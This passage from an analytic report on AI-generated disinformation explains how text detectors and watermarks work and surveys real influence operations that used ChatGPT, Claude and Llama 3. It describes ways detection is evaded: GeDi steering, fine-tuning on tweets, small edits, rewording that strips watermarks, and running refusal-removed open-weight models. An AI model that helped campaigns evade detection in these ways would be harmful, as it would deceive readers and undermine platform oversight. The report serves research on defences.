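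The 92 per cent accuracy depends on having thousands of articles known to come from the opponent, though. When the team had only 16 to 256 of them and added articles from a smaller Grover to make up the shortfall, accuracy was about 78 per cent.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer deliberately adds to text as the model writes it. The best-known scheme for text is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. SynthID-Text changes only how the program picks each token, unlike PPLM, an earlier project led by Sumanth Dathathri, which changes the model's internal state.

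The program holds a tournament for every token. Suppose a restaurant review has reached "The soup was" and the tournament has two rounds. The program draws four candidates according to the model's probabilities: "delicious", "cold", "delicious" again and "salty". It then combines a secret key with the most recent tokens to produce a random-looking 0 or 1 for each word in each round.

| Candidate | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
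|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | 0 |
| salty | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, "cold" beats one "delicious" and "salty" beats the other. In round 2, "salty" beats "cold", so the program writes "salty". The program breaks ties at random. Different preceding words would have produced different values and perhaps another winner. Averaged over all possible values, each word wins with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the watermark doesn't favour particular words. Google tested this on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' feedback.

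To check a text, someone with the key recalculates the values and averages them:

Score(x) = (1 / mT) · ∑ ∑ gₗ(xₜ)

where T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds (30 in most of the experiments), and gₗ(xₜ) is the value of the t-th token in round l. A person who writes without the key picks words regardless of their values and scores about 0.5. Watermarked text scores higher. The check doesn't need the language model at all.

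The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had. In the first round, two different words have a 3 in 4 chance that at least one has the value 1, but two copies of the same word have only a 1 in 2 chance. The winner's expected value is therefore

0.5 + 0.25 × (probability that the two candidates differ)

With the probabilities used earlier for "The soup was" (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), two candidates differ 71.5 per cent of the time and the expected value is 0.68. After "a glass of red", where "wine" has a probability of 0.96, the expected value is 0.52. If every position had the same probabilities as "The soup was", a single round would put a 20-token post 1.6 standard deviations above chance, which happens fairly often by luck, and a 200-token text 5 standard deviations above, which almost never happens by luck.

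Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models and models trained on human feedback tend to be more certain of the next token, which weakens the watermark. Detailed prompts may also weaken it, since fixing the topic, side and arguments leaves the model fewer choices of words.

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival scheme, still treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art among watermarks of its kind. However, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that text watermarks seldom survive rewording, and Google DeepMind (2024) concedes that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". Watermarks also cover only the models whose developers add them. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the sampling program and can leave the watermark out.

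### Does steering hide the traces?

Stiff and Johansson ran the most direct test of whether control makes text harder to detect. They reasoned that a capable attacker would train a public model on other texts and steer it towards a narrative rather than use it unmodified. A detector that works on plain GPT-2 output might fail on text from such a model.

They generated news with the smallest and largest versions of Grover. For social media, they fine-tuned four copies of a mid-sized GPT-2, one each on tweets, Reddit comments, Yahoo answers and Yelp reviews. They tried four detectors: the largest Grover, a smaller and a larger version of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, and a copy of the larger one trained further on news, tweets and Reddit comments. Half of each test set was human-written, so guessing would again be right 50 per cent of the time.

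| Text, without steering | Average tokens | Grover | OpenAI, smaller | OpenAI, larger | OpenAI, larger, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, smallest Grover | 575 | 94.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| News, largest Grover | 571 | 87.0% | 83.7% | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 173 | 68.4% | 82.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Yahoo answers | 51 | 59.3% | 73.4% | 81.0% | 82.4% |
| Tweets | 21 | 54.0% | 65.3% | 66.6% | 82.2% |
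| Reddit comments | 17 | 55.0% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 70.0% |

The OpenAI detectors were at least 83 per cent accurate on news, but 61 to 82 per cent accurate on tweets and Reddit comments. Grover, which was trained only on news, was barely better than guessing on these posts.

Stiff and Johansson then steered some of the generators with PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state, or GeDi, which uses a second model to adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens. They used PPLM with a list of military words or a sentiment classifier, and GeDi to make posts negative or about food.

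| Text | Steering | OpenAI, larger | OpenAI, larger, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, largest Grover | None | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| News, largest Grover | PPLM, military | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Tweets | None | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| Tweets | PPLM, military | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Tweets | GeDi, food | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| Tweets | GeDi, negative | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Reddit comments | None | 69.3% | 70.0% |
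| Reddit comments | GeDi, negative | 58.5% | 57.9% |
| Yelp reviews | None | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Yelp reviews | GeDi, negative | 87.1% | 78.7% |

PPLM made little difference to detection accuracy overall. GeDi usually lowered it, and on tweets, negative steering reduced the accuracy of the detector with further training from 82.2 to 67.0 per cent. Without that training, the same classifier's accuracy rose from 66.6 per cent on unsteered tweets to 73.7 per cent on the steered ones. The detector with further training seems to have learned patterns specific to one generator, which GeDi then changed. Length may explain the other detector's improvement, since the negative tweets averaged 37 tokens and the unsteered tweets 21.

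Stiff and Johansson suspect that GeDi lowered detection accuracy because its texts stay more human-like. That is plausible, but they also penalized repeated tokens with GeDi and not with PPLM, so some of the drop may come from the penalty.

They also checked the quality of the steered texts, because a detector that catches only incoherent text is of no use. For every combination of generator and steering method, each of them spent about ten minutes on a file of 3,000 random samples. GeDi controlled the topic well, and its short posts were very hard to tell from real ones, but longer steered articles tended to lose coherence. PPLM more often produced repetitive text or failed to change the topic. They concluded that a large model such as Grover combined with GeDi is a more viable threat than PPLM, although their detection results include no news steered with GeDi.

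The detectors had mixed results on texts from other people's generators. Human readers had done no better than chance at identifying Max Weiss's fake Medicaid comments, while the four detectors were right 68 to 73 per cent of the time. On tweets from real bot accounts, the detector with further training fell to 67.8 per cent, while the one without it reached 77.6 per cent. Small edits to the generated texts defeated the detectors.

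The most useful result for social media was that accuracy rose from 82.2 to 98.9 per cent when Stiff and Johansson joined ten tweets from the same source and classified them together. This is about what one would expect if the errors were independent, since a majority vote of ten judgements, each 82.2 per cent likely to be right, would then be right 98.8 per cent of the time with ties broken at random. Pooling tweets this way works only if an account doesn't mix human and machine writing. All the texts were in English, as the researchers acknowledge, though real operations use many languages.

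### Why 95 per cent accuracy is not enough

These tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but on a real platform the proportions may be very different. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that a detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written posts and 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 human posts. Only 95 of the 590 flagged posts, or about 16 per cent, are machine-written.

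In general, if b is the share of posts that are machine-written, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

b · t / (b · t + (1 − b) · f)

When machine-written text is rare, a detector's false positive rate matters far more than its detection rate. In the example, where 1 per cent of texts are machine-written, raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent only lifts the share of flags that are correct from 16 to 17 per cent, but cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 0.1 per cent lifts it to 91 per cent. At the 82.2 per cent accuracy that Stiff and Johansson report for single tweets, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct if errors were equally common on human and machine-written tweets.

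### Long documents and short posts in 2026

Detectors have largely solved this problem for long English documents. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 collections, including essays, news and fiction. They asked Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's general-purpose model, who had written each text. It caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written ones, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Pangram flagged none.

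Those documents averaged 751 words. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show what happens to probability-based detectors as texts shrink. A score averaged over n tokens varies from text to text in proportion to 1/√n, so human scores spread out when texts are short. If someone sets a threshold that z standard deviations of human scores separate from the mean at length n₀, the share of human texts beyond it at length n is

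f(n) = 1 − Φ(z · √(n / n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of human texts at 200 tokens (z = 1.645) should therefore flag about 36 per cent at 10 tokens. The measured figure for Binoculars was 29 per cent.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length controls false alarms, but the detector then misses most short machine-written passages. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, Binoculars caught 59 per cent of machine-written passages at 200 tokens, 22 per cent at 50 and 10.5 per cent at 10. On a platform where 1 per cent of texts are machine-written, only about 11 per cent of the texts it flagged at 200 tokens would be machine-written, falling to 4 per cent at 50 and 2 per cent at 10.

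| Detector and text | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, 10 tokens | 10.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, average 751 words | 97% | 0.01% | 99% |
| The same, with more false alarms | 97% | 0.5% | 66% |

The last row is included because one error in 9,687 documents is too little to estimate a rate reliably. When Desai and colleagues tried Gemini on newly published news, it flagged 0.5 per cent of the articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, though some of those flagged may have been machine-written. Detection rates in the main test were also lower for texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model the wording, which is how a campaign would normally work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 detected machine prose in 81 per cent of these texts, compared with 96.5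 per cent of fully machine-written ones, but the first group includes human documents that a model had barely edited.

Trained classifiers usually do better than probability measures. In tests reported in *MELD* (2026), three commercial classifiers caught 96 to 99.7 per cent of machine-written texts while flagging 1 per cent of human ones, compared with 70 per cent for Binoculars and 46 per cent for GLTR, which both use probability measures. But detectors still have the weakness that Stiff and Johansson found. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) finds that an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa matches more elaborate designs, but that all of them struggle with unfamiliar kinds of text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) warns that a high benchmark score does not reliably show that a detector will work in practice.

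Language is one such change. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) collected posts in 22 languages from five platforms and had seven models paraphrase them. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers trained on these posts reached 0.98, but the best ready-made detector reached 0.76. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier, the one in Stiff and Johansson's test, was trained only on English and scored 0.35, worse than guessing, and 0.13 in Hungarian. *CEAID* (2025) also found that purpose-trained detectors beat statistical ones in Central European languages, by more than 10 per cent.

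### Steering by request and by fine-tuning

Campaigns today would steer text with a plain request or a fine-tuned model instead of PPLM or GeDi. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested both plain requests and fine-tuned models. They extracted the topic and stance of each of 11,000 human tweets on 11 contentious subjects, such as Brexit and climate change, and asked models to write a new tweet with the same topic and stance.

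| Who or what judged the tweets | GPT-4o, plain request | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61% | 54% |

Choosing the topic and stance of the tweets did not make them harder to detect. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were longer than real ones and had far more emojis, whatever their message. Fine-tuning on ordinary tweets removed most of these differences. The 71.6 per cent is also a best case for detection, because the classifier was trained on text from the same model it was tested on, and people running a campaign would keep their model private. For one small open-weight model, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent when the classifier was trained instead on text from a related model, fine-tuned on more tweets from the same collection.

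Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had models imitate 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Giving the model a user's earlier conversations made its posts harder to detect, lowering the best classifier's AUC from 0.986 to 0.953. That classifier and its variants did well in nearly every language except Chinese, but they were trained on similar posts. On single tweets from real AI-run accounts, which were not in the training data, none had an AUC above 0.72.

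Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that pooling helps. Averaging the scores of all the tweets from each account raised the best AUC from 0.72 to 0.99, and 20 tweets were enough for about 0.97. These accounts date from 2023, and they were fairly easy targets because researchers had found them through posts that gave the bots away. Still, two teams working years apart with different generators found that accounts are much easier to classify than posts. A campaign can respond by spreading its posts over more accounts, but accounts are often its largest expense.

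### Machine-written and deceptive are different things

When Grover appeared, a machine-written news article was unusual enough to be suspicious. Even then, some honest websites used templates to turn financial data into news stories, as Zellers and colleagues noted. Machine writing is now ordinary. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. It also cites an audit that found signs of AI use in roughly 9 per cent of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025.

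Legitimate machine-written text creates a second base-rate problem, which better detectors can't solve. Suppose that 24 per cent of the posts on a platform are machine-written, and that a disinformation campaign used a model to write 1 per cent of all posts. A perfect detector would flag every machine-written post, but only about 4 per cent of the flagged posts would belong to the campaign. The others might include a shop's product descriptions or a post that someone had asked a model to translate.

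Dawkins and colleagues point out that models help people write clearly in a language they don't speak well. Detectors may also wrongly flag these people's unaided writing more often than that of fluent speakers. Treating every flag as evidence of deception could therefore lead to false accusations against them whether or not they used a model.

A detector also doesn't show whether a text is true. If a diner asks a model to tidy up an honest complaint about cold soup, a perfect detector will flag it, but it will pass a false complaint that a restaurant chain paid a person to write. Some campaigns may deceive readers only about who is writing. In that case the text of a single post would prove very little, but it helps to learn that one model wrote the posts of fifty supposed strangers, especially if the accounts were also created on the same day or post at the same times.

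## What have real disinformation campaigns done with language models?

In 2021 Stiff and Johansson knew of no state that had used a language model in an information operation. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations that used its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). State media, advertising firms and people working alone have run such operations. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies whose models the operators used, and much of the rest comes from researchers who study the websites where the text appeared.

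### One site before and after it adopted a model

DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, provides the clearest evidence of what a language model changes. Researchers at Clemson University traced the site to a Russian propaganda campaign. It mostly copied its stories from other outlets until September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the two periods in *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. The older articles were a fairly demanding standard, since human journalists had written much of their text.

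The study covers only one site, DCWeekly, and has no comparison site that did not use a model. DCWeekly's operators might have expanded anyway, for example because an American presidential election was approaching. But the study observed a real propaganda team choosing its own methods, which a laboratory experiment cannot do.

DCWeekly's best-known story, published in late 2023, falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. The claim had first appeared in a video on an obscure YouTube channel, and the BBC found that it later influenced debate in the US Congress. The site's thousands of other articles mainly helped it look like a working newspaper.

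### CopyCop moves to its own server

In May 2024, the security company Recorded Future described a larger network of false news sites, which it named CopyCop and connected to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. Researchers had also connected him to DCWeekly. At first CopyCop used OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from real news outlets. The operators steered the models with plain requests, some of which they carelessly published along with the text. One asked for a conservative stance against the French government's policies.

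In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop had added at least 200 websites since March and had switched to running its own copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, in versions that other people had altered to remove refusals. The US Treasury had described a similar arrangement in December 2024, when it imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. According to the Treasury, the centre had built a server for generative AI tools with support from Russian military intelligence, so that foreign hosting companies could not block its work.

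This evidence is indirect, since it rests on published text and a government's account of a server in Russia. But the two sources are consistent, and the switch makes sense for a network that risked losing its OpenAI accounts. The switch also suggests that the operators did not need the best model available. Llama 3 was more than a year old, and rewriting a news story with a political slant is an easy task for a modern language model.

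### How investigators rate the reach of an operation

OpenAI and Anthropic use the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo devised it for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
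| 4 | Beyond social media, into news outlets |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The categories describe where content travels. In the earlier formula N · r · e · d, a high category suggests more readers (N · r) but doesn't show how large or lasting the effect on them is (e and d). A remark by one prominent person can also raise an operation's category even if almost no one reads the operation's own posts.

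### The first operations that OpenAI exposed

In May 2024, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations that used them. None of these early operations scored above Category 2, a low rating, according to The Decoder. A Chinese network had generated praise for China, and an Iranian one had produced articles against Israel and the United States. Some operators also generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular. A few gave themselves away by publishing messages that identified a language model as their source.

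All of the campaigns mixed generated text with other material. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, the main challenge.

A year later, the operators were also using ChatGPT for office work. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation called "Sneer Review", which generated critical comments about a game and then a long article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash. The operators also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of the operation. OpenAI's investigators found that the accounts' behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review.

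In June 2026 OpenAI described a network that criticised American tariffs. In its prompts, the network asked for output that included President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. A plain request could therefore set the target of the criticism, which PPLM's sentiment classifier could not do.

### Nine operations that used Claude

The most detailed record so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's most capable models.

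| Target or setting | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main uses of Claude | How they steered it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | Talking points in each request | 4 |
| Six continents | A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 false news sites | Set format and political slant | 2 |
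| Malaysia | An Istanbul technology company | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news, false dossiers | Census and voter data for each constituency | 2 |
| Russian state media | Four people supplying the outlets | Articles, captions, voice-over scripts | Source material and a required framing | Not rated |
| Iranian state propaganda | People at three institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | Official bulletins and invented personas | 3 |
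| Bangladesh | One person | False headlines and stories for videos | A program that requested fixed batches | 3 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition movement | Impersonation, articles, Instagram posts | Shared files of standing instructions | 2 |
| Kenya | One person | Political tweets | Talking points and hashtags | 1 |
| Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan | One person linked to Emirati officials | Reports, testimony, profiles of politicians | One doctrine file for hundreds of sessions | 3 |

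The French agency could control the stance of its articles, which GPT-2's users could not. It had Claude rewrite a single news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, using a set layout, length and number of links. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, each in a tone suited to its region. The network produced at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response, even though the agency ran more than 250 accounts to comment on them.

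The Kenyan operator asked a language model for exactly 50 tweets at a time, written to look like spontaneous remarks from ordinary citizens. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

Several operators kept their instructions in files that they reused across sessions. The Emirati operation's doctrine file set the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide, and the Iranian exiles' files contained banned words, approved sources and the movement's founding ideas. Such a file works much like a control code that its author can revise in minutes.

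The exiles' operation also shows that a model can now closely imitate a specific person. An operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy their style and hold live political conversations with their contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator in each batch. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The operator intended the videos for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The system ran with little human oversight, so the operator avoided most of the reviewing time, the largest part of the cost model. An operator can skip review when every story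 can be made up and the audience is unlikely to check.

Claude did not do everything the operators asked. One operator wanted it to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the material to anonymous sources. Claude also marked some claims as unverified for someone working on Russian state media, who told it to present them as confirmed. When a person makes the claims and supplies them to a model, the model does not have to decide what the text should assert, which is what language models do worst.

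Much of Claude's work was not meant for the public. In the Central African Republic, the operator used it to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to decide which staff to keep. The Iranian institutions used it to write planning documents for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic notes that such work would otherwise need a fully staffed office.

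Reach depended heavily on having an existing audience. The operation in the Central African Republic broadcast daily on a local radio station set up in 2017 by the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group. At least some of the text that Claude wrote for Russian state media went on air, but the only Telegram post for which Anthropic gives a view count had about 2,000 views. Most of the content in the nine operations drew little or no genuine engagement.

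The ratings are not entirely consistent, so a difference of one category between two operations means little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience. Under the original definitions, that operation would be closer to Category 2, which is where Anthropic put the Iranian exiles even though they had satellite television and radio.

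### A false research institute

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community in Israel, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The operation relied on the reputations of scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, whom the institute's website listed among its experts. The website also ranked countries by "sovereignty" on an index that favoured Russia.

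The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute and replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter site. They wrote their prompts in Russian, mostly asked for English text, and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. One of them also generated German posts criticising Ukraine and the European Union. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the website. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them under the wrong author's name.

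Copying an article takes less work than generating and checking one, and an academic paper makes an unknown institute look more serious than machine-written text would. The drawback is that anyone can search for the original.

Most of the posts had few views. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Jessica Brandt, who formerly led the US intelligence office that tracks foreign influence, puts more emphasis on the false institution than on its audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. She adds that Meta found the operators trying to place fake research papers on real academic sites. In an unsigned statement, the institute has disputed press coverage of the findings.

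Brandt also thinks that AI let the operators avoid the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. That is only partly true here, because a language model removes mistakes only from text that someone runs through it. One article on the site called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, and a supposedly American Telegram channel promised a perspective on "hazzy".

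### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, describes two further operations. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person the operators seem to have used to run a research platform called the Social Research Center. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

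The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. The exceptions included false "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

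People wrote most of what the research platform published. The operators hired researchers in Latin America, who apparently worked in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the platform, many of which contained original research.

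The operation's most successful deception involved schools. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. According to the operators, some schools sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

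OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. But it warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports are poor evidence of what they achieved. ChatGPT may have helped them persuade their superiors more than the public. The press stories are firmer evidence, because OpenAI could find them independently.

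The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT much more directly to produce published text. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that they wrote their prompts in Persian. ChatGPT revised the long English articles, drafted the emails to editors, and generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

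OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of the invented writers, Ervin B. Hoskins, had an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper. Articles under his name also appeared in *Middle East Monitor* and on Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos says its staff do not review posts in the community section, where one of the personas published. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that is a poor measure of how many people read the articles.

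The comments drew few views or replies. OpenAI put them in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The articles had editors and established readerships, whereas the operators posted the comments only from their own accounts. The model and subjects don't explain the difference, because the same operators used the same model on the same subjects for both.

### Is writing the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that there was already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, and that most people saw little of it, while a small group that actively sought it out consumed most of it. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, additional supply mainly competes with what already exists. They doubted that better quality would matter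 much, since producers could already make more polished material and often did not bother. A personalised message also has to reach the right person to persuade anyone.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reached a similar conclusion from actual cases. In 2024 they examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. For the deceptive uses, they thought people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Many of their examples were images, audio or video, so the finding applies less directly to text, but the argument about demand still applies.

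The 2026 cases give this view considerable support. The French agency's 8,913 articles were rated Category 2, whereas Dark Clark reached Category 5 with little generated text that OpenAI could see. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI found that operations that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. It also wrote that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

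Bogus Bylines is harder to fit into the argument because the writing helped the operation get its articles distributed. An editor will probably reject an article in poor English but may publish a polished one that comes with a convincing letter. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operation placed only about six articles a month, which one person could easily have written by hand, but the operators may not have had anyone who could write like an American columnist.

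The objection is therefore stronger against volume than against quality. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, discusses this distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns change public opinion is still an open question.

A more ambitious reply is that AI will soon distribute disinformation as well as write it. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues argue this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). They describe groups of AI agents that keep a stable identity and memory, join real communities, coordinate with one another and adjust their messages based on how people respond. Such agents could make it seem that many independent people share an opinion. If people tend to adopt views that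 seem popular, such a campaign could create some of the demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier treat as a limit.

Parts of this system already exist. The Iranian exiles' agent had a long-term memory and talked to real people, and the Istanbul company used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 accounts. But the company's operation stayed in Category 2, and a request for one million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account suggests that real views were hard to get. None of the nine operations provides evidence that a crowd of invented people changed a real community's beliefs. The *Science* article's forecast is reasonable given how quickly agents are improving, but the operations that reached the most people in 2026 still did so through radio stations, newspapers and unsuspecting human helpers.

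### What the developers cannot see

A company can examine only the prompts that pass through its own service. CopyCop hosts its own model and sends nothing to Meta, so an operation like it would never appear in a report based on a developer's records. Skilled operators also have the most reason to leave hosted services, so the published cases may over-represent careless ones.

Even among users of hosted models, the number of undetected campaigns is unknown. OpenAI's 30 cases would imply 30 missed operations if it finds half of those on its services, and 270 if it finds one in ten. No evidence supports either rate. A rise in exposed operations from one year to the next could mean more operations, better detection, or both.

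A developer may also see only part of an operation it does find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation by an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner found that Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the Wagner Group, had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Lautman notes that Dark Clark's operators took credit for some of Politology's activities, but OpenAI could not establish whether the two were the same organisation. Dark Clark's missing campaign texts could therefore have come from human writers or from another company's model.

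The evidence on reach is biased in both directions. Anthropic often intervenes while an operation is still being built, so a low rating may understate the reach it would have had. But Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, and operators inflate their own results. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes that Anthropic could not verify.

The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic also do not show what the operators would have done without a language model, whereas DCWeekly provides a before-and-after comparison. Nor do the two companies record how many drafts the operators discarded, how long they spent checking the rest, or what they would have paid a writer. The cost model requires these figures, which are still missing for real campaigns.

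## What can developers, platforms and governments do to reduce the risk?

Developers can limit access to a language model, train it to refuse some requests, and ban customers who misuse it. Platforms can remove the accounts that spread a disinformation campaign's texts, and governments can require labels on machine-written text or punish deception. Many of these measures work only while a campaign's operators depend on a company's service, so they have much less effect on a network like CopyCop, which runs its own copies of Llama 3.

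### OpenAI holds GPT-2 back

OpenAI first tried to reduce the risk by delaying release. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It released the other three over the next nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
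|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and OpenAI's own detector |

(The smaller versions have slightly higher parameter counts here than in the original paper, because OpenAI later corrected its figures.)

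Solaiman and colleagues explain that larger versions tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to study each one before deciding about the next. It also hoped the delay would give people time to become warier of what they read. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the unreleased versions, either under a legal agreement or through an interface that let them generate samples. Each agreement required long negotiations, and every additional partner increased the risk of a leak.

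OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly prompted by press coverage, but the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The talk had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse and released the full model.

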